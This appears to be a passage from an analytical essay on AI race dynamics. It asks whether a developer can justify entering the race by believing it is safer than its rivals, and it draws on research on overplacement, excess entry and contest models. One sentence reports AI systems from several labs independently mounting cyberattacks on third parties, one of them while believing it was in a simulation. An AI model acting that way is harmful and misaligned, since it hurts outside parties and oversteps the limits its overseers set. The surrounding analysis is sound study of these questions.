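Rendall and colleagues write that building AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so developers who discard safety may reach superintelligence first. Carelessness is also an advantage in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* explains, a competitor's score in that model is its capability minus its safety, so each cut in safety improves its chance of winning. But a more careful company can still win if it is capable enough. A company with capability 1.5 and safety 0.8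 scores 0.7, which beats the 0.5 of a careless company with capability 0.6 and safety 0.1. Carelessness therefore decides the race mainly between companies with similar capabilities.

A rival's carelessness may also depend on its position, as it did for the players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. If companies behave similarly, a rival that cuts corners while trailing might take more care in the lead. An entrant that judges the rival by its conduct while trailing could therefore overestimate its own safety advantage. It should instead estimate how the rival would behave if the entrant stayed out and the rival were winning. However, the experiment was an idealised game, and companies have habits and staff that don't change with every shift in position.

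The weakest of the four claims already appears in company policy. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, describe a provision in OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework for cases where another developer has a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then relax its own safeguards if they stayed "more protective than the other AI developer". That condition alone would let any of the four 10% companies rise to 59%. OpenAI's other condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, therefore matters much more.

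Even if a developer is right that its entry lowers the total risk, the remaining risk may still be one that nobody should accept. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, consider a company that feels forced to continue because others are already racing. They argue that even if the danger is as low as Amodei's 10% to 25%, the company should be "begging world leaders" to stop the race.

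### The argument from symmetry

Suppose a developer believes the correct claim, that it is sufficiently safer than whoever would win without it. Counting can't refute this, since it may be true. The argument from symmetry instead questions the developer's grounds for believing it:

1. Its rivals have similar evidence.
2. They have similar motives for thinking well of themselves.
3. They have reached the same conclusion about themselves.
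4. They cannot all be right.

Developers in this position therefore tend to conclude that they are safer whether or not it is true, so their conclusion is weak evidence that they are.

The first two premises are plausible approximations. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reported in September 2026 that AI systems from several labs had independently mounted cyberattacks on third parties, so an incident-free record no longer sets many developers apart. But the evidence isn't identical. According to the same report, an Anthropic model attacked another company while wrongly believing it was in a simulation, whereas OpenAI's model knew what it was doing. As for motives, Axios describes the big labs as competing for the same business, consumer and government customers.

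The third premise is weaker. Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who all justify speed by their belief that they are safer than their rivals. But the positions he attributes to them differ, so all three could be right. Amodei wants leverage over the industry's safety standards, Musk wants a "maximum truth-seeking AI", and Altman wants democratic AI as a hedge against authoritarian alternatives. By December 2026 the companies' leaders also sounded less self-assured. After several of them called for limits within hours of each other, Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) concluded that they "don't trust themselves, or each other", though a developer could agree with that and still think it was less dangerous than its rivals.

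Where the premises do hold, Bayes' rule shows how little the conclusion is worth. Suppose there are five developers, each with a 20% chance of being the safest before anyone speaks. A developer calls itself the safest with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.8 if it isn't. These numbers are invented, but they represent a group in which nearly everyone is confident. Then:

P(safest, given the claim) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 22%

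A developer's claim to be the safest raises the probability that it is by only 2 percentage points, because developers that aren't the safest make the claim almost as often. Declining to make the claim would be stronger evidence, lowering the probability to about 11%. If all five developers make the claim, each one's probability returns to exactly 20%. The claim would be valuable evidence if developers that aren't the safest rarely made it. If they made it with probability 0.1 instead of 0.8, a developer that made the claim would have a 69% probability of being the safest.

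A developer can apply the same calculation to itself. If it would probably have thought itself the safest whether or not it was, that belief should barely raise its confidence. In the first column of the table, a developer with a 22% chance of being the safest, and an equal chance of each other rank, has an expected edge of about 0.3 points, but it needs 5. To reach 5, it would have to be at least 52% sure that it was the safest, which requires evidence more than four times as likely to appear if the developer is the safest as if it isn't.

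### Evidence that rivals might lack

The main objection is that a developer judges its safety from evidence it has seen, such as its test results, its security and how its managers behave when a launch is late, rather than from its own confidence. If it knows something its rivals don't, the first premise fails, and their confidence may matter little.

The objection is sound in principle, but the evidence has to be something a less careful developer would rarely have. A published safety framework isn't enough, because thirteen organisations had one by October 2025, by Williams and colleagues' count. Sincere staff and a safety team are also weak evidence if most rivals have them. Better evidence would come from the same people running the same tests on several companies' models. Williams and colleagues note that companies have sometimes collaborated on evaluations, and cite a collaboration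 between OpenAI and Anthropic. Restraint that hurt a developer's own interests would also help, if rivals in the same position had shown none.

Testimony from people who have worked at more than one company would also help. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had also worked at OpenAI. Savage Minds' *Counterfeit Righteousness* reports that he suggested OpenAI was the worse of the two, because many people there had "not deeply internalised the civilisational stakes". That is one man's impression, but it compares the two companies from the inside, which a founder's statement about his own company cannot do. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* recounts that Coxon also said neither company was acting responsibly, so the comparison is little comfort to Anthropic.

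Most of a company's private evidence is about its own safeguards, not its rivals'. Williams and colleagues explain that a company can easily underestimate its rivals' safeguards because rivals may keep them secret for commercial or security reasons, a model's behaviour may not reveal them all, and different methods can work equally well. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards. Underestimating rivals makes a company's safety edge look bigger, and Williams and colleagues worry that it will also lead the company to lower its own protections.

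Suppose five identical companies each have ten equally good safeguards and publish six of them. Each company knows of ten safeguards at home and six at each rival. All five wrongly conclude that they are the safest, although none is vain or has misread its own evidence, because they forget that their rivals have private evidence too. A company with four unpublished safeguards should expect its rivals to have about four as well. Likewise, a developer that has kept quiet about a near miss should suspect that others have done the same.

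Benoît and Dubra make this more exact with an example of two firms. One firm is more skilled than the other, and neither knows which. The better firm always passes a certain test, and the weaker firm passes half the time. A firm that passes can reasonably be two-thirds confident that it is the better one. Half the time both firms pass, so both can reasonably have that confidence. But if each learns that the other also passed, both should return to 50%.

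An AI developer usually can't see its rival's test, but it may see that the rival is confident, which suggests that the rival has passed some test of its own. The philosophy of disagreement addresses how much that should lower the developer's confidence.

Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, recommends choosing rules that would be good for anyone in a similar situation, and that help people find out whether racing first is the best path or "hubristic self-delusion". In the example of the five identical companies, all five enter if the rule is to enter whenever your own evidence persuades you that you are safer, but none does if the rule is to enter only when the same outside examiner, with access to everyone's safeguards, puts you far enough ahead.

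## What psychology has measured about rating oneself above others

Outsiders learn little from a developer's claim to be the safest if nearly every developer would make it. Psychologists have measured for decades how readily people rate themselves above others, mostly by studying students and drivers. Their results depend a good deal on what they ask people to rate.

### Three kinds of overconfidence, and optimism

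Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers had been using one word for three different errors:

- Overestimation is thinking one's own performance or prospects better than they are. A student who believes she answered five questions correctly, when she answered three, has overestimated her score.
- Overplacement is thinking oneself better relative to others than one is. A student who believes hers was the best score in the class, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself.
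- Overprecision is being more certain of one's beliefs than the evidence allows. When researchers ask for a range that is 90% sure to contain, say, the length of the Nile, the ranges people give contain the right answer less than half the time.

Moore and Healy measure overplacement as the lead a person believes she has over someone else minus the lead she really has. In the earlier illustration, a developer put its own catastrophe risk at 10% and its rivals' at 30%, when its own was really 27%. It believed it was 20 points safer than its rivals but was only 3 points safer, so it overplaced itself by 17 points.

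Overplacement is the main threat to premise 2, while overestimation can be harmless to it. A developer that thinks the whole technology is safer than it is may underestimate both its own risk and its rivals' by 10 points, which leaves its edge unchanged. Overestimating its chance of winning does more harm, because the inequality for entry multiplies the edge by that chance.

Overprecision matters because it makes a developer trust its own evidence too much. Suppose a developer initially estimates its safety edge over rivals at zero, give or take 10 points (one standard deviation), and its internal evidence then suggests an edge of 20. If the developer believes this evidence is also accurate to within about 10 points, Bayes' rule gives the evidence half the weight, and the developer estimates its edge at 10. If the evidence is actually accurate only to within 30 points, it should get a tenth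 of the weight, and the estimate should be 2. A developer that needs an edge of 5 to enter would therefore enter if it overestimated the accuracy of its evidence in this way, but stay out if it judged the accuracy correctly.

Optimism bias is the tendency to expect better outcomes for oneself than the evidence warrants. In a 1980 study described by Benoit and colleagues, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked students to compare themselves with the average student on their chances of various outcomes, such as getting a good job offer before graduation or developing a drinking problem. Students in such studies tend to think that good outcomes are more likely for themselves and bad ones less likely. In *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) distinguish these predictions about the future from people's ratings of the abilities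 and traits they already have. They also describe a "holier than thou" effect, in which more people predict that they would do the right thing in a situation than actually do it when they are in that situation.

A developer that says it is careful today is rating itself and may be overplacing itself, meaning that it ranks itself too high relative to others. If it says it will still be careful when a decisive lead is in sight and investors are waiting, it is making a forecast, which is also subject to optimism bias. The careful-entrant argument needs both statements to be true.

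### Drivers, and people in general

The best-known study, *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?* (Svenson, 1981), asked 161 people in Sweden and the United States to rank their driving against that of the other participants, some on safety and some on skill. Among the Americans, 88% thought they were safer than the median driver in the group and 93% thought they were more skilful. The Swedish figures were 77% and 69%.

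Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated the study online with 1,203 American drivers and got much the same result. On a scale like Svenson's, 93% rated themselves safer than the median and 91% more skilful. When people could also choose "50% (average)", the share claiming above-median skill fell to 78%, though the share for safety barely changed. The drivers compared themselves with everyone in their state, so most of them could have been better than the median if the sample was unusually good, but it's unlikely that as many as 93% were. Koppel and colleagues collected only ratings, so nobody knows which drivers were wrong.

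*Drivers' Assessment of Their Own Driving Ability* summarises a postal survey of about 1,300 Swedish drivers who had held a licence for two years or less. The more skilful they thought they were, the less defensively they said they drove. This is a correlation between self-reports, and recently licensed drivers are a special group. But if developers behave similarly, a high opinion of their own skill would raise r as well as hide it, because a company that trusts its engineers to catch problems may leave itself less room for error.

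Zell and colleagues combined results from 124 articles covering more than 965,000 people. On average, people rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above the average person, which psychologists count as a large effect. The gap was larger for personality traits, such as being considerate or dependable (0.89), than for abilities (0.51).

They also tested whether journals had inflated these figures by preferring positive results, and most of the tests suggested little inflation. Under the harshest assumption, the overall effect fell to 0.50, which is still medium-sized, but the effect for abilities fell to 0.09, close to zero. The evidence that people overrate their character is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they overrate their competence. A developer that claims to be the safest is claiming both the character to be careful and the competence to control a powerful AI system.

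Moral character seems particularly easy to overrate. *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* (Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman, 2022) cites a study in which prisoners compared themselves with people outside prison and rated themselves above average on most of the socially valued traits they were asked about, even though they plainly had some evidence to the contrary from their own conduct.

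### Could all these people be reasonable?

The strongest objection to this literature comes from Benoît and Dubra, who gave an example in which 60% of drivers could reasonably think themselves better than average. Under their limit on rational belief, the share of people who think they are above the median, multiplied by how sure they are, can't exceed 50%. The surveys didn't measure how sure people were, so if 93% of drivers say they are safer than the median, they can all be reasonable provided none is more than about 54% sure (0.93 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50).

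More extreme rankings are harder to reconcile with rational belief. Benoit and colleagues report that 82.5% of Svenson's American drivers placed themselves in the top 30%. If each meant "I am at least 50% sure that I belong there", at least 41% of the drivers would have to be in the top 30% for their beliefs to be accurate, so some of them were overconfident. But if drivers were reporting the average of all the skill levels they thought they might have, even this result is consistent with rational belief. *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average* (2013) also explains that most drivers may really be safer than the mean, because accidents aren't normally distributed among drivers.

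A better test makes people bet on their ranking. In a 2009 experiment, Benoit and colleagues gave 134 people an easy quiz of logic and maths puzzles, then offered them choices between pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet paid $10 if their score was in the top half of quiz-takers, and the second paid $10 with a known probability. The researchers had worked out in advance what would count as overplacement. For instance, if more than 60% of people thought they had at least an even chance of being in the top 30%, their beliefs couldn't all be reasonable, because more than 30% of people (0.6 × 0.5) would then be expected to place in the top 30%. People's choices stayed within these limits, although they looked overconfident on the surface.

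The same researchers' later experiments also used easy quizzes, and they did find some overconfidence. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015) conclude that a rational population caring only about money could not have produced the results. Some doubt remains, because a person who enjoys betting on himself may take the bet on his score without overrating it. On balance, overplacement on easy tasks looks real, but it is probably much smaller than the 93% figure suggests.

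Other experiments suggest that motive plays a part, as well as limited information. In one that Zell and colleagues describe, researchers gave the "average person" the same ratings that participants had earlier chosen for themselves. Participants still rated themselves higher, which no private evidence could justify. In another, people who had just received bad feedback about their intelligence rated themselves further above average than people who had received none. People still make overly favorable predictions about themselves when offered money for accuracy, so most seem to believe their ratings and aren't only boasting.

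Self-ratings can still be informative when people generally overrate themselves. Zell and colleagues point out that people can all rate themselves too highly and still be in the right order. If five developers each underestimate their own risk by 15 points, the one with the lowest estimate is still the safest, although all five overstate how safe they are compared with the others. For abilities, self-ratings match the true order only moderately well. Across 22 earlier meta-analyses, the average correlation between people's ratings of their own ability and objective measures was 0.29.

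### Choosing a plan, and choosing a standard

People can also come to overrate themselves by making sensible choices. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, Van den Steen (2004) considers people who start with different beliefs, trust their own, and choose whichever action they think is most likely to succeed. They are more likely to pick an action whose chances they have overestimated than one whose chances they have underestimated, because overestimated actions look better.

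Suppose three approaches to controlling a powerful AI system each have a 50% chance of working. Every developer estimates each approach's chance at either 70% or 30%, with equal probability, and adopts the approach it rates highest. Seven times in eight, at least one approach gets the high estimate, so a developer's average confidence in its own approach is 65%. If its rivals' estimates are unrelated to its own, it gives their approaches 50% on average. Each developer therefore sees an average advantage of 15 points over its rivals, although none has a real advantage.

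Benoît and Dubra's drivers have beliefs that are right on average. If a group of them each see a 5-in-9 chance of being in the top third, about five in nine will be. Van den Steen's people are wrong on average, even though each has chosen sensibly given his own beliefs, and this difference matters for entry. A developer could correct for the error by lowering its estimate of whichever approach it likes best, but it would have to doubt the starting beliefs that made it like that approach.

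People can also rate themselves above others because they use different standards. Santos-Pinto and Sobel (2005), in *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments*, observe that drivers disagree about what good driving is. Someone in a crowded city values parking, and someone in a cold climate values control on ice. Each practises the skill he values, judges everyone by that skill, and finds himself better than most.

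Their model can be worked through for two AI companies. Each has 100 units of effort to divide between testing its models for dangerous behaviour, t, and protecting them from theft, p. Both agree that more of either is better and that each extra unit helps less than the one before, but they weigh the two differently:

Company A's measure of safety = 2√t + √p

Company B's measure of safety = √t + 2√p

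A puts 80 units of effort into testing and 20 into protection, and B does the reverse, because each chooses the split that scores best on its own measure. Each company then scores itself 22.4 and the other 17.9. Each would rate the other as its equal only if the other put in about 56% more effort. Neither company has misread any evidence, and both may know exactly what the other does.

Psychologists describe a less innocent version, in which people start from their strengths and settle on a definition that favours them. Zell and colleagues cite a 1989 finding by Dunning and colleagues that people rate themselves further above average on abstract traits. Later studies found the same for vague traits and for those that outsiders can't easily check. An old survey of about a million American students taking a college entrance test fits this pattern. In it, 60% thought themselves above average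 in athletic ability, 70% in leadership and 85% in getting along with others. Athletic results are public, so outsiders can check them more easily than how well someone gets along with people.

"Safe" is a vague word of this sort. For a developer it can mean that its models rarely misbehave in tests, that thieves can't steal them, that it publishes its risks, that it moves slowly, or that no single person will control the result. OpenAI's founders emphasized the last of these in 2015 when they compared themselves with Google. Anthropic's comparison in 2026 was with developers "less focused on safety", which describes how much attention they give to safety but not what that attention achieves. Two companies could each be safer by the standard they care about most, so both could be right and the public would still learn very little from their claims.

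The careful-entrant argument must use the same standard for every company, because r is a single quantity. To get from "we test our models more thoroughly" to "our risk is 5 points lower", a developer has to know how much its testing reduces the risk and how much its weaknesses elsewhere add. In the example, if theft turned out to be the main danger, A's superiority by its own measure would be a reason for it to stay out. A developer can reduce the ambiguity by naming the measure before comparing itself with others, and by letting a rival or an outsider choose part of it.

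### When the task is hard

The better-than-average effect reverses when people find something difficult. Justin Kruger showed this in 1999 by having students say where they stood among their peers on eight everyday abilities, from the 0th percentile to the 100th. Korbmacher and colleagues give his results:

| Ability | Average percentile people gave themselves |
|---|---|
| Driving | 65 |
| Riding a bicycle | 64 |
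| Saving money | 62 |
| Using a computer mouse | 59 |
| Telling jokes | 47 |
| Playing chess | 28 |
| Juggling | 27 |
| Programming | 25 |

Kruger attributed this to people thinking mainly about themselves. They know they juggle badly, and they forget that almost everyone else does too. Korbmacher and colleagues confirmed the pattern with 756 American participants. They also made the same abilities easier or harder by describing them differently, for example as driving an automatic car at home or a manual car abroad on the other side of the road, and people rated themselves higher relative to others on the easier versions. Zell and colleagues looked at seven studies that had directly compared easy and hard abilities, and found that people placed themselves 1.10 standard deviations above average on the easy ones and 0.52 below average on the hard ones.

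Moore and Healy offer an explanation that needs no self-absorption. A person who has just taken a quiz knows something about her own score and less about anyone else's. Her best guess about another person therefore lies between what she expected before the quiz and how she did herself:

Expected score of another person = β × (score expected beforehand) + (1 − β) × (own score)

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when people's abilities vary more. If β is one half and the expected score is 5, someone who scores 9 guesses that others scored 7, and someone who scores 1 guesses that others scored 3. So someone who scores high on an easy quiz thinks she did better than the others, and someone who scores low on a hard quiz thinks she did worse.

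People are uncertain of their own test scores, so their estimates lean towards what they expected. In an experiment where 82 participants each took 18 ten-question quizzes, the average score on hard quizzes was 0.71, but people believed they had scored 1.50. On easy quizzes they averaged 8.86 and believed they had scored 8.64. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but rank themselves too low relative to others, and on easy tasks they do the reverse.

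Many AI developers say that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, is extremely hard. By the logic of the quizzes, that should lead them to rate themselves below their rivals. A company that had expected a 50% chance of success, and whose own work then suggested 20%, would guess that its rivals have about 35%. It would conclude that it was the more dangerous company and stay out of the race. A company whose work went better than expected and suggested 90% would guess 70% for its rivals and enter. The hard-easy effect would therefore leave the race to the optimists. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that people who thought the problem was truly hard did not found AI companies.

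Some companies say the danger is grave and still think themselves the safer choice. Several things could explain this without rejecting the experiments. In Moore and Healy's account, how people rank themselves against others depends on how hard a task is compared with what they expected. A founder who always expected a 20% chance, and then found a 20% chance, has no reason to think rivals are doing better. Founders also choose to compete, unlike students given a quiz in an experiment. *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* (Cain, Moore and Haran, 2015) reports experiments in which the minority who chose to compete on a hard quiz thought they had beaten the average on it.

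Another possibility is that developers are comparing themselves on something easier than alignment. Any well-funded company can care about safety, hire a safety team and publish a policy. A founder can sincerely believe that nobody knows how to control a superhuman system and that his company at least takes the problem seriously. People are modest about hard abilities, such as controlling such a system, but not about traits such as seriousness. If the founder uses his confidence in his company's seriousness as an estimate of r, he credits the company with a safety edge based on the part of the comparison where self-ratings are least reliable.

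Whether a developer rates itself above others may also depend on how likely it thinks catastrophe is. Moore and Healy cite findings that people think rare events, good or bad, are less likely to happen to them than to others. A developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% sees disaster as the rare outcome, and may easily feel that it would happen to somebody else. If it puts the chance at 90%, success becomes the rare outcome, and it may feel that somebody else would have to achieve it. No experiment has tested this on AI developers, but the findings suggest that overplacement is more likely in those who think the danger is serious but manageable than in those who think it is overwhelming.

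### From students and drivers to companies

Zell and colleagues found the better-than-average effect about equally large in students and non-students, with effect sizes of 0.77 and 0.78. Expertise does little to prevent it. In one survey, 94% of the teaching staff at the University of Nebraska rated themselves above-average teachers, and Koppel and colleagues cite a study in which social psychologists, whose field studies the effect, thought they were better researchers than their peers. The effect shrinks with age, from a predicted 0.88 at 20 to 0.66 at 45, so a typical chief executive may be less prone to it than a typical participant.

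The nearest evidence about founders comes from a 1980s survey of almost 3,000 entrepreneurs, described by Cain and colleagues. In it, 81% put their chance of success at 70% or higher, and 33% put it at 100%. Given how many new businesses fail, this is strong evidence that entrepreneurs are optimistic about their own businesses, and it bears on a developer's estimate of q. It doesn't directly show whether they think they are safer or more ethical than their competitors.

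A company's view of its own safety depends on more than its founder. It also comes from test results, internal arguments and sometimes outside reviewers, any of which might correct a flattering first impression. They might also strengthen it, if people who doubt the company leave and those who admire it apply for jobs. People also tend to favour what is theirs. Zell and colleagues cite studies in which people rated their own partners and children above average. Employees may view their company in the same way, but families lack formal procedures such as audits, and none of these studies tested how a group that has such procedures judges itself.

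The psychology may fit companies better than its samples suggest in one respect. People tend to rate almost any individual, even a randomly chosen stranger, above "the average person", apparently because an individual is easier to like than an abstraction. AI companies often compare themselves with unnamed developers in general, which invites the same mistake. Naming the developer that would otherwise win would remove that part of the bias, though people also rate themselves above specific individuals.

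The size of the error is much harder to apply to AI developers than its direction. The experiments measure it in standard deviations, percentiles and quiz points, and nobody knows how to convert those into percentage points of catastrophe risk. A developer that believes it has a 20-point edge and needs only 5 points can learn from this research that its estimate is probably too high, but not whether it is off by 2 points or 17.

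## Overconfidence and excess entry in experiments and models of competition

In a 1980s survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 81% gave their own business at least a 70% chance of success, but only 39% gave businesses like theirs at least that chance, according to *Excess entry, ambiguity seeking, and competence* (Grieco and Hogarth, 2004). About three-quarters of new businesses no longer exist after five years.

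Excess entry occurs when more firms join a market than can make money in it. Overconfidence is one possible cause. Some founders may instead plan to make a quick profit and leave, or treat a start-up like a lottery ticket, expecting to lose but hoping for a very large prize. The lottery explanation does not fit well with founders saying they will probably succeed. But founders face no penalty for a wrong answer in a survey, and some do have better prospects than most. A laboratory market avoids some of these problems because the experimenters set the payoffs and can measure everyone's skill.

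### A market with room for a few

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Lovallo and Camerer (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*. Its rules appear in Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, who later repeated it. In each round, 12 to 16 people started with $10 and learned the market's capacity, which was 2, 4, 6 or 8. They all decided at the same time whether to enter. Anyone who stayed out kept the $10. If the capacity was 4, the four highest-ranked entrants made profits of $20, $15, $10 and $5, and every other entrant lost $10. The profits always added up to about $50, so once the market was full:

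Total profit of all entrants = $50 − $10 × (number of entrants − capacity)

With a capacity of 4, nine entrants break even as a group, and a tenth puts the group $10 in the red.

Each person made 24 of these decisions. In 12 rounds, the ranks were random. In the other 12, they depended on how well people did on brain teasers or a quiz about sports and current events, both given only after all the decisions were made. The random rounds measure each person's willingness to gamble, so if people enter more often when skill counts, a taste for risk can't be the reason.

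Lovallo and Camerer also varied whether the invitation mentioned skill. For some sessions, they told people that quiz performance would affect the payoff and that those who were very good might earn "a considerable sum of money". The table gives the average total profit per round and the average number of entrants beyond capacity, calculated from the profit formula.

| Invitation | Profit, ranks by chance | Profit, ranks by skill | Entrants beyond capacity, chance | Entrants beyond capacity, skill |
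|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not mention skill | $19.79 | $10.83 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Mentioned skill | $13.96 | −$13.13 | 3.6 | 6.3 |

When ranks depended on skill and people knew this before they signed up, entrants lost money on average.

Lovallo and Camerer tested whether people entered because they underestimated the competition by asking them in every round how many would enter, and paying them for correct forecasts. Grieco and Hogarth note that most people's forecasts were unbiased. People foresaw the competition and entered anyway, because they expected to do better than the other entrants. If ten people enter a market with a capacity of four, the average entrant loses $1, but someone who is confident of coming second expects to make $15.

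Skill attracted about 0.9 extra entrants per round when the invitation hadn't mentioned it, and about 2.7 when it had. Lovallo and Camerer attributed this difference to reference group neglect, in which people forget that their competitors also chose to compete because they think they are good. Someone who knows more about sport than 80% of the students on a campus can expect to do well in a random group of them. But if only the best-informed 40% answer the invitation, that person is in the middle of the group.

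AI founders may make this mistake too. A founder may worry about safety more than 80% of people in the technology industry and still be only average among founders who started AI companies because of that worry. He became confident because he was the most careful person in most rooms, but he was comparing himself with a different group.

### What happened when others repeated the experiment

Six of the original eight sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka tested whether the result would hold for a mixed group by running the experiment twice with equal numbers of men and women. The first run had 118 participants in New Zealand and used mazes and a quiz on sports and current events. The second run had 112 participants in the Czech Republic and used addition problems, at which men and women did equally well.

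The table shows how much lower average total profit was when ranks depended on skill rather than chance. A larger difference means that ranking by skill attracted more entry. Payoffs in the Czech experiment were in crowns and numerically ten times larger, so the table shows them divided by ten.

| Experiment | Fall in profit, invitation did not mention skill | Fall in profit, invitation mentioned skill |
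|---|---|---|
| Lovallo and Camerer | 8.96 | 27.09 |
| Danková and Servátka, New Zealand | 1.46 | 4.79 |
| Danková and Servátka, Czech Republic | 5.00 | 0.63 |

Profits were lower in every comparison, but in both new experiments the difference between the two kinds of invitation was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.19 in each). When Danková and Servátka looked only at the six New Zealand sessions that used the quiz, they found weak evidence of the original effect (p = 0.084). Entrants as a group made a profit in 72% to 84% of rounds, so there was little excess entry of any kind.

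In New Zealand, women who knew in advance that the quiz would count entered in 27% of their decisions, compared with 43% for other women. The corresponding rates for men were 48% and 45%. The women who knew also scored lower on the quiz than the men in their sessions, so they were right to be cautious.

Danková and Servátka conclude that the original finding does not hold for groups that include both men and women. It did not hold in their data, but that doesn't mean the presence of women explains the difference. If overconfident entry were mainly a male habit, the men in the new experiments should have been more attracted than the women to competition based on skill, but Danková and Servátka found no such difference. They mention other possible reasons, including the different countries, the twenty years between the studies and the two sessions of business students in the original.

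Using the new experiments to test reference group neglect also has a problem. People who had answered the invitation that mentioned skill scored no better than the others, so they had no stronger competition to neglect. Lovallo and Camerer did not report how their participants performed, so nobody can tell whether those participants faced stronger competition. Reference group neglect is still a plausible mistake for people who have chosen to compete, but the experiments don't show how common or how harmful it is.

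### Easy markets, hard markets and familiar ones

Overconfidence leads to excess entry only in some markets. Moore, Oesch and Zietsma found in 2007 that too many people enter markets that seem easy and too few enter markets that seem hard, as expected from the hard-easy effect.

Grieco and Hogarth doubt that the extra entry in Lovallo and Camerer's experiment came from overconfidence. People usually dislike betting when they don't know the odds. But Heath and Tversky found in 1991 that people who consider themselves experts on football would rather bet on football games than on a random device. If people like to bet on things they feel competent at, they will enter more often when skill counts, even if they don't overestimate their chances.

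To separate the two explanations, Grieco and Hogarth gave 60 people a test of general knowledge and logic, and 52 of them stayed to make six choices between two bets. One bet had a known 50% chance of winning. The chance of winning the other was the person's percentile on the test, which they didn't know. A control group faced the same choices, but their unknown odds had nothing to do with skill. People chose the bet with unknown odds 47% of the time when it depended on their own performance, and 33% of the time when it didn't.

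Half of the first group had taken an easy version of the test and half a hard version. On average, people who took the hard version overestimated their score by 2.4 questions, while those who took the easy version underestimated theirs by 1.8. Yet the two halves chose the ambiguous bet about equally often. Grieco and Hogarth conclude that feeling competent affects whether people choose the bet, but overconfidence doesn't.

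The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Grieco and Hogarth measured overestimation, but the bet depended on how people ranked against others, and people tend to err in the opposite direction when judging their rank. The two errors could therefore have cancelled out. Participants' later estimates of their own rank support the conclusion better. Those estimates implied an average 58% chance of winning, which matched the true average. The true average was above 50% because people with low scores had been more likely to leave. So as a group, participants weren't overplacing themselves. Even after Grieco and Hogarth removed the eight highest scorers, which brought the true average down to 50%, the others chose the ambiguous bet more often than the control group did.

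People in the same experiment also confused their scores with their rank. After they learned their scores, people who had taken the hard test chose the ambiguous bet less often (1.7 times out of six, down from 3.2), and people who had taken the easy test chose it more often (3.8 times, up from 2.6). This could be sensible for any one person, since a disappointing score is some evidence of a low rank. But a group's average rank within itself can't fall, so people who had taken the hard test seem to have forgotten that it was hard for everyone.

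A preference for their own subject would make AI researchers want to build AI even if they judged their chances correctly, so correcting their estimates might do little to keep them out. But this preference is no reason to think their entry makes anyone safer.

### How overconfidence changes effort and entry

In the market game, people decide only whether to enter. Developers also decide how hard to race, and overconfidence can affect this as well. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, study it with a standard economic model in which a player's chance of winning a prize is its share of everyone's effort. An overconfident player thinks its own effort counts for more than it does, by a factor λ (lambda) greater than 1:

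Chance the player believes it has = λ × own effort / (λ × own effort + rivals' effort)

If λ is 2, the player thinks each dollar it spends does the work of two. In the simplest version of the model, where effort costs its own value in dollars and all *n* players are equally overconfident, each player spends this share of the prize:

Effort = λ(n − 1) / (λ + n − 1)²

For a prize of $100, the formula gives the following spending per player.

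| Number of players | Accurate (λ = 1) | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25.00 | $22.20 | $16.00 |
| 3 | $22.20 | $25.00 | $22.20 |
| 5 | $16.00 | $22.20 | $25.00 |

With only two players, overconfidence always reduces effort, because a player who thinks it is well ahead of its one rival sees little point in trying harder. A player with four rivals expects to lose most of the time even if it is overconfident, so extra effort seems worthwhile, and more so if it thinks that effort counts double. More overconfidence raises effort as long as λ is less than n − 1. Five players with λ = 2 spend a total of $111 competing for a $100 prize. Even a mild bias can raise total spending to the value of the prize. With five players, this happens when each thinks it has about a 28% chance of winning instead of the true 20%.

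More overconfidence always increases the number of entrants, even when it makes the contest more expensive. Suppose anyone who stays out can earn $4 elsewhere. If everyone judges their chances accurately, five players enter and spend $16 each, or $80 in total. If everyone has λ = 2, nine enter. Each still spends $16, so the total rises to $144. Each believes it has a 20% chance of winning and expects to gain $4, but the true chance is 11% and the average player loses about $5.

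Overconfident players can also drive accurate ones out. If five players with λ = 2 are already spending $111, a newcomer who judges its chances correctly would gain only about 90 cents in expected winnings from its first dollar, so it stays out. In a contest like this, the players left may all be overconfident. But overconfidence doesn't necessarily help the least able players win. In a case Santos-Pinto and Sekeris model, some players are less able than the rest but believe themselves equally able. These players put in less effort than their abler rivals and are less likely to win.

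Each player in this model knows that its rivals are overconfident but thinks its own estimate is correct. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris cite a survey in which experienced financial managers thought other managers were likely to be overconfident but did not see it in themselves. If AI developers are similar, telling them that their industry is overconfident may change little, because each will think it describes the others.

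Judging by the model, when several companies are racing, moderate overconfidence will probably bring in more of them and may make each one race harder. Both effects would increase c, the risk that entry adds by speeding everyone up. With only two serious contenders, overconfidence could slow the race instead. Effort in the model means anything that helps a player win, with no separate role for safety, so we can't use the model to tell whether a developer that races harder also takes less care.

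### Safe and unsafe choices in a two-player race

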